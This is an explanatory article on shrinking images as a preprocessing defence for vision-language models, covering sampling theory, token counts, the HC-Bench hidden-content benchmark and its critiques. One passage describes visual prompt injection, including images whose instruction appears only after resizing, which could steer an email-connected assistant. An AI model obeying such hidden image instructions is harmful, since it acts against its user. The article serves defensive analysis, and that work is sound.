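# Downsampling images as a preprocessing defence for vision-language models

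## What happens when an image is shrunk before a model reads it?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents, answer questions about photographs, operate computer screens and check uploads for banned content. Downsampling makes an image smaller by computing fewer pixels from the original ones. When downsampling is used as a preprocessing defence, software shrinks the image before the model receives it, in the hope that the smaller copy is harder to misread or abuse. This doesn't require retraining the model or looking inside it, but the smaller image holds less information.

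A picture 1,024 pixels square can look like an ordinary scene while its broad light and dark areas spell "New York". A person who steps back or squints can read the words. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) gave one such image to five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five found the words when the image measured 32 to 128 pixels, but none did at any larger size, including 1,024 pixels.

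Suppose a door in the same picture has a label with capital letters 20 pixels tall. A current model should read it easily at full size. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested seven models on printed codes and found that, on an image 1,024 pixels wide, each could read half the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. Shrinking the picture to 64 pixels reveals the large words, but it also divides every length by 16, which leaves the label's capitals 1.25 pixels tall and unreadable.

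### Spatial frequency and the sampling limit

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each of which stores a brightness, usually for each of three colours. Spatial frequency is how quickly the brightness rises and falls along a row of pixels. Gravel and foliage have a high spatial frequency because their brightness changes every few pixels. The outline of a hill, or of a letter that fills an eighth of the picture, has a low frequency because it changes slowly. A low-pass filter removes the fine texture and keeps the broad shapes. Blurring, a familiar example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which cancels rapid changes in brightness and leaves slow ones almost unchanged.

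The number of pixels in an image limits how much fine detail it can hold. Recording a repeating pattern takes slightly more than two samples per period. Two samples can capture the light half and the dark half, but they can also both land where the wave crosses its average, and then they record no variation. If the small image keeps one sample for every *s* original pixels, only patterns with periods longer than 2*s* pixels can survive. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels across to 64 makes *s* 16, so the limit is 32 pixels.

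That limit explains why shrinking the picture preserves "New York" but not the label. If "New York" stretches across the whole picture, each of its eight characters, counting the space, is about 128 pixels wide. Its strokes might be 25 pixels wide with gaps of the same width, giving a period of 50 pixels, which is above the limit. The label's strokes are perhaps 3 pixels wide, with a period of 6, so no resizing method can preserve them in a 64-pixel image.

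What happens to patterns too fine for the smaller image depends on how the software samples pixels. Suppose the carrier texture, the detailed surface scene that contains the words, includes stripes with a period of 15 pixels, and the software keeps every sixteenth pixel. Each sample lands one pixel further along the stripe cycle than the last, so 15 samples cover one full cycle from light to dark and back. The small image then shows about four broad stripes that don't exist in the original. This effect, called aliasing, can be worse for hidden content than plain loss, because the false stripes appear among the coarse shapes, where the hidden word is, and no later filter can reliably separate the two. Applying a low-pass filter before sampling prevents this by fading the fine stripes to an even grey.

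### Resampling kernels

A resampling kernel is the rule that determines which original pixels contribute to each new pixel, and with what weights. In the running example, each new pixel stands for a 16 by 16 block of 256 original pixels.

Nearest-neighbour resampling, the "every sixteenth pixel" method just described, copies one pixel from near the middle of the block and discards the other 255, so it aliases badly. Bilinear resampling blends the four pixels around the sampling point, with weights that fall linearly with distance. Bicubic resampling blends sixteen pixels and gives some of them slightly negative weights, which keeps edges sharper but can leave faint halos beside them. Area resampling takes the plain average of all 256 pixels. It reduces the false stripes from the 15-pixel pattern to a sixteenth of their contrast, because sixteen neighbouring pixels contain one full cycle,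 which averages out, and one pixel left over.

Bilinear and bicubic resizing can work differently in different software. When an image is enlarged, bilinear needs only four neighbouring pixels to compute each new one, and bicubic needs sixteen. In a sixteenfold reduction, kernels of that size skip most of the pixels in each block, and the result aliases nearly as much as nearest-neighbour. Some software therefore widens the kernel in proportion to the reduction, so that bilinear uses a window of 32 by 32 pixels and bicubic uses one of 64 by 64. The Python library Pillow always does this, but the bilinear and bicubic modes of OpenCV, another common library, do not. Two people who both report "bicubic to 64 pixels" may therefore have given their models quite different images.

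Bicubic resizing is a common default in the models' own software. A copy of the preprocessing code for Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face uses it. Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, which prepares video frames for the later Qwen3.5, also defaults to bicubic, with anti-aliasing on.

### From pixels to image tokens

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai et al., 2024) describes the usual design of a VLM as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Before the image reaches the encoder, the service or the model's own code fits it to its size limits, a step that users seldom see. This may resize a picture that the user has already shrunk. The service or code then divides the result into patches, small squares that are typically 14 or 16 pixels a side.

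The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a list of numbers and mixes information between patches, so that each list also reflects its patch's surroundings. The connector converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words, and in many models it merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring lists into one. The language model processes the resulting sequence of image tokens together with the tokens of the user's question, and does not receive the pixels.

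Later stages therefore cannot use any detail that resizing discards. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) list this loss first among the ways image size causes errors. They also describe two subtler effects. Moving the patch grid by a few pixels changes which features cross a patch boundary, and shrinking the image puts more of the scene into each patch. Resizing does both at once, so even a mild reduction that erases nothing important can change the model's answer.

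Some models resize every image to a fixed size. The software for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, pads each image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 576 tokens (24 by 24), according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The encoder limited the resolution. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model, notes that open encoders of that type went no higher than 336 pixels. The first Qwen-VL worked the same way at 448 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

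LLaVA-1.5 takes images at a fixed size, so its software enlarges the 64-pixel copy again, by a factor of 5.25. Enlarging doesn't restore the lost detail, so the encoder receives a blurred picture of the normal size, and the language model receives 576 tokens, as it would have for the original. For this model, shrinking acts only as a low-pass filter, so any change in its answers cannot come from a shorter sequence of tokens. Gemini's current models share part of this behaviour. Vohra and Xu found that at the high setting an image with sides in the ratio 4:3 becomes 38 by 28 tokens whether it is small or huge.

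In Qwen models from Qwen2-VL onward, the number of image tokens grows with the size of the image. Shrinking an image for these models removes fine texture and usually makes the token sequence much shorter.

### Counting the tokens

Qwen2-VL cuts an image into patches of 14 pixels and merges them two by two, so one token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. For an image of width *W* and height *H*, the count is

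tokens = round(*W* / 28) × round(*H* / 28),

or roughly *W* × *H* / 784. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for Qwen2.5-VL, GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL, and a version with 16-pixel patches for Qwen3-VL.

For the 1,024-pixel square, 1,024 / 28 is 36.6, which rounds to 37, and 37 × 37 makes 1,369 tokens. For the 64-pixel square, 64 / 28 is 2.3, which rounds to 2, and 2 × 2 makes 4 tokens. Shrinking the image cuts the number of tokens by a factor of about 340, and each remaining token covers a quarter of the scene.

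Four tokens is also this model's minimum for an image. In the code on Hugging Face, the smallest permitted image is 56 by 56 pixels, which is 4 tokens. A 64-pixel square is rounded down to that size and a 32-pixel square is enlarged to it, so going from 64 pixels to 32 saves no tokens. The code returns an error if either side is under 28 pixels, so a widescreen image shrunk to 32 pixels on its long side would fail because it is only 18 pixels high. This copy of the code also sets a default maximum of 1,280 tokens, which would reduce the 1,024-pixel square from 1,369 tokens to 1,225. The model card that Qwen publishes for the 7-billion-parameter version gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 tokens, which would leave the square at 1,369.

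Newer Qwen models have a much higher minimum image size. Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter* enlarges any image with fewer than 65,536 pixels (256 by 256). The 64-pixel copy therefore reaches the encoder at 256 by 256 and, since each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, yields 64 tokens.

Claude also uses squares of 28 pixels, but the formula in Anthropic's *Vision* guide rounds up, where Qwen2-VL rounds to the nearest whole number. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, this is because the service pads the right and bottom edges with blank pixels to the next multiple of 28. A 64-pixel square therefore uses 9 tokens. OpenAI's models divide images into squares of 32 pixels. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* states that "Smaller images are not enlarged", and in its worked example each square counts as 1.2 tokens.

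| Model | Size at which a 64-pixel square reaches the encoder | Tokens for 64 pixels | Tokens for 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336, enlarged | 576 | 576 |
| Qwen2-VL (model-card limits) | 56 × 56 | 4 | 1,369 |
| Claude | 84 × 84, including blank padding | 9 | 1,369 |
| Qwen3.5 | 256 × 256, enlarged | 64 | 1,024 |
| OpenAI (calculator example) | 64 × 64 | about 5 | 1,229 |

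Li and colleagues call their zoom-out method, which resizes an image to between 32 and 128 pixels before sending it, "model-agnostic", meaning that it requires no change to a model's architecture and no further training. The label is fair in that sense, since anyone who can resize a file can use the method, but the effect may not be the same on every model. The table shows that one 64-pixel file can become anything from 4 to 576 tokens. Anthropic also warns that Claude may hallucinate or make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, which includes the whole zoom-out range.

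### Three aims that share the name "defence"

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, collected 1,076 images, typically profile photos, from a working moderation system. In each one, someone had worked text into the coarse structure of the picture. In that system's traffic they saw web domains, contact details and slogans that people could read but for which the reviewing model reported no text. The attacker here wants people to read the message and the model to miss it, so the defence succeeds when the model reads it too. Shrinking the image can help because it removes the carrier texture, though in these tests it recovered only part of the text.

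Crafted pixel changes are a different problem, in which an attacker computes small alterations, often too faint for a person to notice, that push the model towards a wrong answer. The defender only wants to remove them. Averaging 256 pixels into one should cancel changes that flip back and forth from pixel to pixel. Changes spread over wide areas will survive, for the same reason that "New York" does. The defence works if the model's answer returns to what it would have been on the clean image and enough detail remains for that answer to be right.

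The third aim is to stop visual prompt injection, in which an instruction is placed in an image so that a model obeys it instead of its user. The defence works if the model doesn't follow the instruction, whether or not it can read the text. Shrinking may erase a command in tiny letters, but it makes a command written in coarse light and dark easier to read. This helps a moderator find hidden text, but it could cause serious harm if the model is an assistant with access to someone's email. An attacker can also exploit the resizing step with an image whose instruction appears only in the smaller copy. High accuracy at finding hidden words is therefore no evidence of protection against hidden commands, and could well indicate greater vulnerability to them.

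## How much does shrinking help models see hidden content?

Li and colleagues tested eleven models on 112 pictures that each hid a word or an object. The models got almost none right without shrinking, and between 91% and 100% right when the pictures were shrunk first. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain with a different model on 84 of the same pictures. At any single width, that model named at most 30% of the objects and 57% of the words. Someone who has to pick one size in advance, without knowing what a picture hides, will probably get results closer to those in *ControlTrace*.

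### The pictures in HC-Bench

Half of the images in Li and colleagues' test set, HC-Bench, hide text, 28 in Latin letters and 28 in Chinese characters. The other half hide objects, eight from each of seven classes, which the team's Hugging Face page for the dataset (JohnnyZeppelin, *HC-Bench*) lists as humans, species, buildings, cartoons, furniture, transport and food. In each half, 28 targets are common, such as the word "Mars" or a bed, and 28 are rarer, such as "Wyvern" or Cologne Cathedral. The rarer targets make it harder for a model to score well by guessing something likely.

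To make each image, the team had a language model write a scene unrelated to the target, such as a monorail running through a futuristic city for Notre-Dame. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 then generated the scene, guided by a ControlNet, an add-on network that pushes a generator to follow a supplied pattern. Here the pattern was the word or the shape of the object. In the Notre-Dame image, the light and dark parts of the city fall roughly where the cathedral's would.

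Li and colleagues kept the ControlNet's weight, which sets how strongly it influences the image, between 1.2 and 1.4, because people could no longer see the target at lower weights and the scene looked unnatural at higher ones. The final images were between 512 and 1,440 pixels in width or height.

Sources differ on the benchmark's size. Li and colleagues give 112 images in the published abstract, slides and poster, but the abstract on a web page for their November 2025 talk at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, gives "over 1,200 images". The larger figure may count trials, since testing eleven models on 112 images makes 1,232. The web page abstract also mentions experiments with fine-tuning and blurring that are absent from the other three sources. The dataset on Hugging Face holds 221 images, made up of the 112, 56 plain images of the objects and 53 "in-the-wild" ones. The slides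 and poster also list a twelfth model, OpenAI's o3, with the same overall range of scores.

### Asking with and without shrinking

Li and colleagues first tried to get the model to find the hidden content without changing the picture. In the direct condition, they asked what was in the image and whether it hid any text or other content. If that failed, they gave a hint that contained the answer, such as by asking whether "POLO" or a cat's silhouette was in the image. In the prompted condition, they told the model to adjust the contrast or brightness and to zoom in or out. In the few-shot condition, they showed it worked examples, each with an original picture, a processed copy and the correct answer.

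For zoom-out, software shrank the picture, kept its proportions and sent it with the original question.

People marked the answers by hand. A hidden word had to match exactly, but for an object the general category was enough, so "face" would count for a hidden Einstein. That is reasonable for testing whether a model sees the shape at all, but it leaves room for lucky guesses and, as the team acknowledges, for judgement. A model that always answered "a face" could get all eight human targets right, which make up 14% of the objects.

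| Model | Direct: text / objects (%) | Hinted: text / objects (%) | Zoom-out: text (%) | Zoom-out: objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 3 | 0 / 5.36 | 0 / 8.93 | 98.21 | 100 |
| Mistral | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10.71 | 96.43 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 / 0 | 1.78 / 3.57 | 98.21 | 100 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 91.07 | 98.21 |
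| Doubao-1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 96.43 | 98.21 |
| Kimi-VL | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 94.64 | 91.07 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.78 / 3.57 | 3.57 / 3.57 | 100 | 96.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.78 / 1.78 | 5.36 / 3.57 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 92.86 | 94.64 |

Each score covers 56 pictures, so one picture is worth 1.8 points and small differences between models mean little. In 1,232 trials per method, the models gave 8 correct answers to direct questions, 9 with advice about zooming, 12 with worked examples, 23 with hints and 1,202 with zoom-out. The low score with hints is striking because a model that simply agreed with its user would have scored 100%. Six of the eleven models never confirmed the right answer when given hints.

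The headline figures slightly overstate the effect shown in the table. In the abstract, Li and colleagues give a baseline accuracy of 0 to 5.36% and "over 99%" after shrinking, but the mean after shrinking over the eleven models is 97.1% for text and 98.1% for objects. Only five models pass 99% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen2-VL-72B got every picture right, and Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed one each. Kimi-VL missed eight. The 5.36% ceiling leaves out the hinted condition, in which Grok 3 reached 8.93% on objects and Mistral 10.71%. Li and colleagues also write on their poster that hints brought no improvement, though with hints Mistral went from none of the 56 objects to six. These discrepancies matter little to the main finding, since even Mistral gained 89 points on objects over its best score without shrinking.

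The team attributes the gain to removing redundant image tokens. It attributes the few remaining errors mainly to thin strokes that merged and to rare objects without a distinctive outline.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these results, especially the near-zero baseline, may not apply to current models. In 2026, however, Peng and colleagues still found hidden text getting past a working moderation system.

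### Choosing the size

The range of 32 to 128 pixels came from the trial with the "New York" picture, in which Li and colleagues compared four size ranges: 8 to 32 pixels, 32 to 128, 128 to 512, and above 512. The 32 to 128 range was the only one in which all five models read the words. In the smallest range, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Qwen2-VL models also read them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-VL failed. In an image 8 pixels across, each of the eight characters would be one pixel wide, or about two if the words were on separate lines, so the successes in that range almost certainly came from images close to 32 pixels.

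One picture, with a single yes or no for each model and band, can't show where in a fourfold range a model works best, or whether a long word in small letters needs the same image size as a short word in large ones. The picture also appears to be part of HC-Bench, because Liu and colleagues' scoring rule for the benchmark accepts both "newyork" and "new york". If so, they chose their range using some of the same data they then used to measure accuracy.

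Li and colleagues also tested "squinting" on the same picture with the same five models, lowering the brightness by 32, 64 or 128 and raising the contrast by 32 or 64. They also tried an enhanced version that combined edge detection, colour segmentation and histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast. Of the 20 combinations of model and setting, only Qwen2-VL-7B with the enhanced version succeeded.

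The plain brightness and contrast settings failed because they change every pixel by the same rule, regardless of its neighbours, so the carrier texture stays as fine as it was. Squinting also blurs the scene, and these adjustments did not reproduce that blur.

### The same pictures at fixed widths

Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to what a practical user would need. They shrank all the pictures of HC-Bench's 56 objects and 28 Latin words to one fixed width at a time, and put the original team's direct question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to one of the models in the table above.

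| Width | Objects named (%) | Latin words read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 32 pixels | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 40 pixels | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 64 pixels | 28.6 | 50.0 |
| 85 pixels | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| 128 pixels | 17.9 | 46.4 |

Rewording the question changed these scores by at most 7.2 points and produced the best result for objects, 30.4% at 40 pixels. Shrinking the images also helps here, raising the number of words the model identifies from 1 to 16 out of 28, and the number of objects from 2 to 17 out of 56. But the older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 100% on text and 96% on objects in the original study.

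Liu and colleagues conclude that the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. Scoring explains some of the gap for objects. A program compared each answer with the target's name, but 14 of the 56 targets are named things or have non-English labels, and six more are categories of person or scene. If the program had wrongly failed all 20 of these, the best score would rise from 17 to at most 37 of 56, or 66%. Accepting answers like "dinosaur" for a Tyrannosaurus could close more of the gap. Scoring doesn't explain the gap for text, because the program accepted any answer that contained the word, while the original team required an exact match.

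Hints might account for part of what is left. Li and colleagues say they gave a hint whenever a direct question failed, whereas Liu and colleagues never supplied the answer. Li and colleagues' zoom-out scores don't separate hinted answers from unhinted ones. If hinted answers counted, a model only had to agree that a blurry thumbnail showed "POLO". The full-size results suggest that these models rarely agreed with a hint merely because it was given, but nobody checked whether that holds for thumbnails.

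Li and colleagues report no single size for their zoom-out scores. If they tried several sizes on each picture and kept one that worked, they measured how often at least one size works, which is an easier test than using the same size for every picture. The second table suggests that choosing a size for each picture would help, since scores were highest at 40 to 64 pixels for objects and at 85 for words. A moderator can also try several sizes on an unknown upload, but has no known answer to check the model's responses against.

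Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, openly used a forgiving test of this kind. They asked the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B about seven versions of each HC-Bench picture and counted the picture as solved if any answer was right. This approach scored higher than zoom-out on the same model, though seven attempts give a model more chances to be right.

### New pictures from the same recipe

Every HC-Bench target was hidden using the same version of Stable Diffusion and the same ControlNet, so the scores don't measure how well shrinking works on content hidden in other ways. They may not even apply to other images made in a similar way. Liu and colleagues generated 3,000 new images of hidden objects with the same ControlNet and a closely related generator, using weights of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 to match HC-Bench. When these images were shrunk to 40 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 9.4%, 13.3% and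 18.2% of the objects, respectively.

Accuracy thus nearly doubled across a range of weights that Li and colleagues treated as a single setting. Whoever makes the image chooses the weight, and would presumably choose the lowest one at which people can still see the message. The original team judged this to be about 1.2, the weight at which shrinking worked worst.

HC-Bench may also overstate how well shrinking works, because models already know the words in it. Liu and colleagues tested this with 25 real words and an anagram of each in the same font. Accuracy after shrinking was 34.8 points lower for the anagrams. The model probably uses its vocabulary to fill in unclear letters, but reordering the letters also changes the word's overall shape, so vocabulary may not explain the whole drop. The web domains and contact details that Peng and colleagues found in real uploads often aren't dictionary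 words, so a model's vocabulary would help less with them.

### False alarms

Every image used for the HC-Bench scores contains hidden content. The scores therefore reflect how often a model misses hidden content, but not how often it reports some in an image that has none, as is the case for most uploads a moderator sees.

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B for false alarms on images shrunk to 40 pixels. They told the model that each image contained a hidden animal or object, but allowed it to answer "none". The model reported hidden content in 10.5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset. It did so for 2.3% of scenes generated with the ControlNet switched off, 1.3% of densely textured scenes, and 2.8% of images in which the ControlNet had embedded only meaningless patterns such as stripes and checkerboards.

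Photographs may produce more false reports because they show real animals and objects, which a model can name as if someone had hidden them. The question's wording probably raises the rates too, and more neutral wording might lower them.

Allowing the model to answer "none" may itself lead it to name fewer targets. On faint object shapes, made at a weight of 1.0, the model named 0.7% of the targets when it could answer "none" and 2.8% when it had to give a name, although the two prompts also differed in other wording. These shapes are fainter than anything in HC-Bench, so the low scores themselves are weak evidence of how the model would perform on that benchmark.

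When hidden content is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce many more false reports than true ones. Suppose one upload in 1,000 hides an object. At the false-alarm rate for photographs, a moderator who shrank every upload and asked this question would receive about 105 false reports per 1,000 uploads and at most one true report.

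## Why does a smaller image reveal what a larger one conceals?

Li and colleagues attribute the failure at full size to the encoder, which produces so many nearly identical tokens that they obscure the hidden shape. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, attribute it to fine texture, which draws the model's attention away from the coarse shapes. Shrinking an image reduces both the repeated tokens and the texture, so the success of zoom-out doesn't show which explanation is right. Other evidence favours texture, mainly the finding that models also improve when the number of tokens stays the same.

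### Counting repeated tokens

Li and colleagues took the vision encoder's output for original and shrunken pictures and compared the tokens at different positions. For two tokens with the lists of numbers *a* and *b*, the usual measure of likeness is

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the numbers in both lists stand in the same proportions and near 0 when the lists are unrelated. The team counted tokens as repeated if their similarity was above 0.95. Pictures of 512 to 1,440 pixels had about 1,000 repeated tokens, and pictures of 32 to 128 pixels had about 10.

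But the total number of tokens falls too. Qwen2-VL makes 1,369 tokens from a 1,024-pixel square and 4 from a 64-pixel one, so the smaller image can't contain 1,000 repeated tokens, whatever it shows. Comparing the share of tokens that are repeated would be fairer. Li and colleagues define their measure as a share but report counts. Ten repeated tokens would be 40% of the 25 that Qwen2-VL makes from a 128-pixel square, but 100% of the 10 it makes from a picture of 128 by 64 pixels. The share of repeated tokens may therefore have risen or fallen after shrinking.

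The team's illustration of the effect is another reason for doubt. It marks 6 consecutive image tokens for a 32-pixel copy of one picture, 10 for a 128-pixel copy and 666 for the 1,024-pixel original. The team does not name the model or give the picture's shape, but these numbers match the *total* token counts that Qwen2-VL's resizing rule gives for a picture twice as wide as it is high. The rule gives 37 × 18 = 666 tokens at 1,024 by 512 pixels and 5 × 2 = 10 at 128 by 64. At 32 by 16, its formula for enlarging very small images gives 3 × 2 = 6, although the copy of the code on Hugging Face rejects a side that short. If the numbers are these totals, the illustration shows only that smaller pictures have fewer tokens.

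Li and colleagues suggest keeping the picture at full size and trimming the repeated tokens from the encoder's output, which would be a much better test. If redundancy were the cause, the model should then read the hidden word. They report no results for this method.

### Gains without fewer tokens

Zooming out raised the share of HC-Bench's hidden content that LLaVA-1.5 found from zero to more than 90%. The improvement can't come from using fewer tokens, because every image reaches the model's encoder at 336 by 336 pixels and yields 576 tokens.

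Larger letters can't explain the effect in LLaVA-1.5 either. If the eight characters of "New York" stretch across the picture, each is about 42 pixels wide when it reaches the encoder, with or without zoom-out. In other models, shrinking the image changes how many patches each hidden letter covers, which might help by itself.

The extra downsampling changes how much detail reaches the model. Reducing a 1,024-pixel original to 336 pixels keeps patterns with periods longer than about 6 pixels. Reducing it to 64 pixels first raises that limit to 32. With clean resampling, the two inputs differ only in patterns with periods of roughly 6 to 32 original pixels, so the benefit must come from removing those patterns. The extra downsampling probably doesn't reduce redundancy, since neighbouring patches of a blurred picture tend to look more alike.

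Tu and colleagues provide more evidence with IlluChar, a set of 1,000-pixel square pictures that hide digits, letters and Chinese characters. Some backgrounds are realistic scenes, made with the same generator and ControlNet as HC-Bench. The others are artificial textures such as stripes, dots and random noise. Blurring the pictures with a Gaussian filter raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 16.7% to 59.4% on the artificial textures and from 3.8% to 24.7% on the realistic scenes. The pictures stayed the same size, so the number of tokens didn't fall.

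The full method adds tokens, yet it raised the same model's overall accuracy from 13.0% to 84.0%. It sends the original image along with three filtered and shrunken copies, each pasted onto a white canvas of the original size. The smallest copy fills 1% of its canvas, and the blank remainder should produce hundreds of nearly identical tokens. If such tokens were the problem, adding them should lower accuracy.

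Some models also read larger hidden characters less reliably than smaller ones. On the artificial textures, without any processing, Qwen3-VL-8B read 48.7% of characters up to 150 pixels in size, 11.4% of those between 200 and 500 pixels, and 0.6% of those of 600 pixels or more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 74.4%, 17.1% and 1.7%. All these pictures have the same dimensions and so, for a given model, the same number of tokens. The large characters aren't especially hard to recognise on their own, since Qwen3-VL-8B read 87.1% of them in black on plain white. But they have the lowest spatial frequencies, furthest from those of the texture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't show this pattern, staying below 2% at every size, and all six models did badly at every size on realistic scenes.

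### Fine texture and attention

Tu and colleagues call their explanation "high-frequency attention bias". To support it they first compared the illusion pictures with clean versions, which show the same characters in black on white. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. The wave (*u*, *v*) completes *u* cycles in one direction across the picture and *v* in the other, and |*F*(*u*, *v*)|² is its energy. The energy at frequency *r* is then

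*E*(*r*) = the sum of |*F*(*u*, *v*)|² over all waves with *r* ≤ √(*u*² + *v*²) < *r* + 1.

The illusion images had significantly more energy than the clean ones in two of the three frequency bands measured, 300 to 400 cycles per image and 500 or more, on both kinds of background. The third band covered frequencies up to 100 cycles per image.

This confirms that the illusion pictures contain more fine detail, but the bands are too broad to show which detail hides the characters. In a 1,000-pixel picture, 100 cycles correspond to a period of 10 pixels, so the lowest band includes both the hidden characters and any texture coarser than 10 pixels. The team found that the best filters for revealing the characters removed everything above 6 cycles per image for the largest characters and above 25 for the smallest. Much of the texture that these filters remove must therefore be in the lowest band.

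In the second step, Tu and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. They used a CLIP-ViT encoder, which learns by matching pictures to captions and is a type that many VLMs build on. They marked the regions with the top 20% of attention scores and calculated what share of those regions lay on the characters.

| Picture given to the encoder | Share of high attention on the characters |
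|---|---|
| Clean characters | Nearly all |
| Illusion, unprocessed | 59.6% |
| Illusion after low-pass filtering | 73.7% |
| Illusion after filtering, shrinking and padding | 88.3% |

The rise to 73.7% is more informative because the filter removes only fine detail and leaves the layout unchanged, so fine detail must have been drawing some of the attention away. The further rise to 88.3% is harder to interpret because shrinking and padding also change the layout. At the scales the team uses, the picture fills at most 16% of the canvas, and the blank white remainder is unlikely to attract much attention.

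Before any processing, 59.6% of the high attention was already on the characters, yet the six VLMs in the study read only 3% to 5% of the characters in unprocessed realistic scenes. Processing raised the attention figure to 73.7%. The comparison is loose because the attention figures come from an encoder on its own, but that increase seems too small to explain the whole difference between failing and succeeding. The texture may also corrupt the shapes themselves, so that a model can attend to the right place and still not recognise a letter.

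Because the filter changes the pixels, the order of cause and effect is unclear. Removing texture could free the model's attention, allowing it to read the characters, or it could make the characters legible, which then draws the model's attention. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that redirects attention without changing the image.

Tu and colleagues checked that the pattern extends beyond CLIP-ViT. They examined attention maps from Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't expose its internals, so they estimated which image regions influenced its output from its responses to altered inputs. In both models, filtering out more of the fine detail moved attention towards the characters and improved accuracy.

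The bias toward fine detail is useful for some tasks. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) describes applying a low-pass filter to the image tokens inside the language model, which smoothed out differences between neighbouring positions. In one of the designs tested, this reduced performance most on reading text and charts, and had less effect on general knowledge and other visual questions. A model that ignored fine detail might find more hidden words, but it would be worse at reading ordinary documents.

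### Why stepping back helps people

People have the same difficulty up close. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, made pictures that look like one thing from nearby and another from a few metres away, such as a tiger that becomes a cheetah. They kept the coarse shapes of one image and the fine detail of another, and added the two together:

*H* = *I*₁ · *G*₁ + *I*₂ · (1 − *G*₂).

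Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two images, *G*₁ is a low-pass filter, and 1 − *G*₂ is a high-pass filter.

Viewing distance affects whether a person sees the texture or the hidden strokes because the eye's ability to resolve a pattern depends on its cycles per degree of the visual field. The number of cycles across a picture is fixed, but the number per degree rises as the viewer moves away. Suppose a picture 30 cm wide has texture with 64 cycles across it and hidden strokes with 20. From 50 cm away, the picture spans about 33 degrees, so the texture has about 2 cycles per degree and the strokes 0.6. From 5 metres, it spans about 3.4 degrees, so the texture has about 19 and the strokes 6. Human sensitivity to contrast drops steeply by 19 cycles per degree, so faint texture fades while the strokes remain visible. Shrinking the picture on the screen has the same effect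 as walking away from it. Squinting blurs the picture, which also removes the texture first.

Oliva and colleagues note that once one interpretation dominates, it is almost impossible to switch to the other at will. The suppressed image looks like noise or blends into the visible one. Blending works best when the edges of the fine image line up with the blobs of the coarse one. In a picture combining a bicycle with a motorcycle, for example, a nearby viewer mistakes the motorcycle for shadows. A ControlNet has a similar effect when it arranges a city's lit and unlit buildings to follow the shape of a cathedral, because each dark patch also makes sense as part of the city.

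Exposure time also affects what people see. In earlier experiments that Oliva and colleagues describe, people who saw a hybrid scene for 30 milliseconds reported the coarse image, and people who saw one for 150 milliseconds reported the fine one. They didn't notice that there were two images. In Tu and colleagues' study, which used longer exposures, the ten participants read about 99% of the hidden characters with unlimited time, and all ten squinted or moved back without being told to. Accuracy fell to 60.0% when each picture appeared for only one second.

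People and models both tend to miss the coarse shapes in a detailed picture, but people can squint or step back to change what reaches their eyes. A VLM that receives one fixed image can't do this unless its software lets it process the picture again. Telling it to imagine doing so is no substitute. When Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to imagine squinting at the picture from far away, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on either kind of background.

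### The usable range of sizes

If shrinking works by removing texture, the new image has to be small enough to lose the texture and large enough to keep the hidden strokes. Both bounds can be calculated from the sampling limit, the shortest period the new image can represent. This is 2*L* / *l* original pixels, where *L* is the original long side and *l* the new one.

Let *p* be the spacing of the hidden strokes, measured from the start of one stroke to the start of the next, and *t* the period of the carrier texture. Keeping the strokes requires *p* > 2*L* / *l*, which rearranges to *l* > 2*L* / *p*. Losing the texture requires *t* < 2*L* / *l*, or *l* < 2*L* / *t*. Together these give

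2*L* / *p* < *l* < 2*L* / *t*.

For the "New York" picture, *L* is 1,024 and *p* is about 50, so the lower limit is 2,048 / 50, or about 41 pixels. If the texture has a period of 16 pixels, the upper limit is 2,048 / 16, or 128 pixels. This range lies inside the 32 to 128 pixels at which all five models read the words. The match at 128 means little, however, because the 16-pixel period is assumed, not measured.

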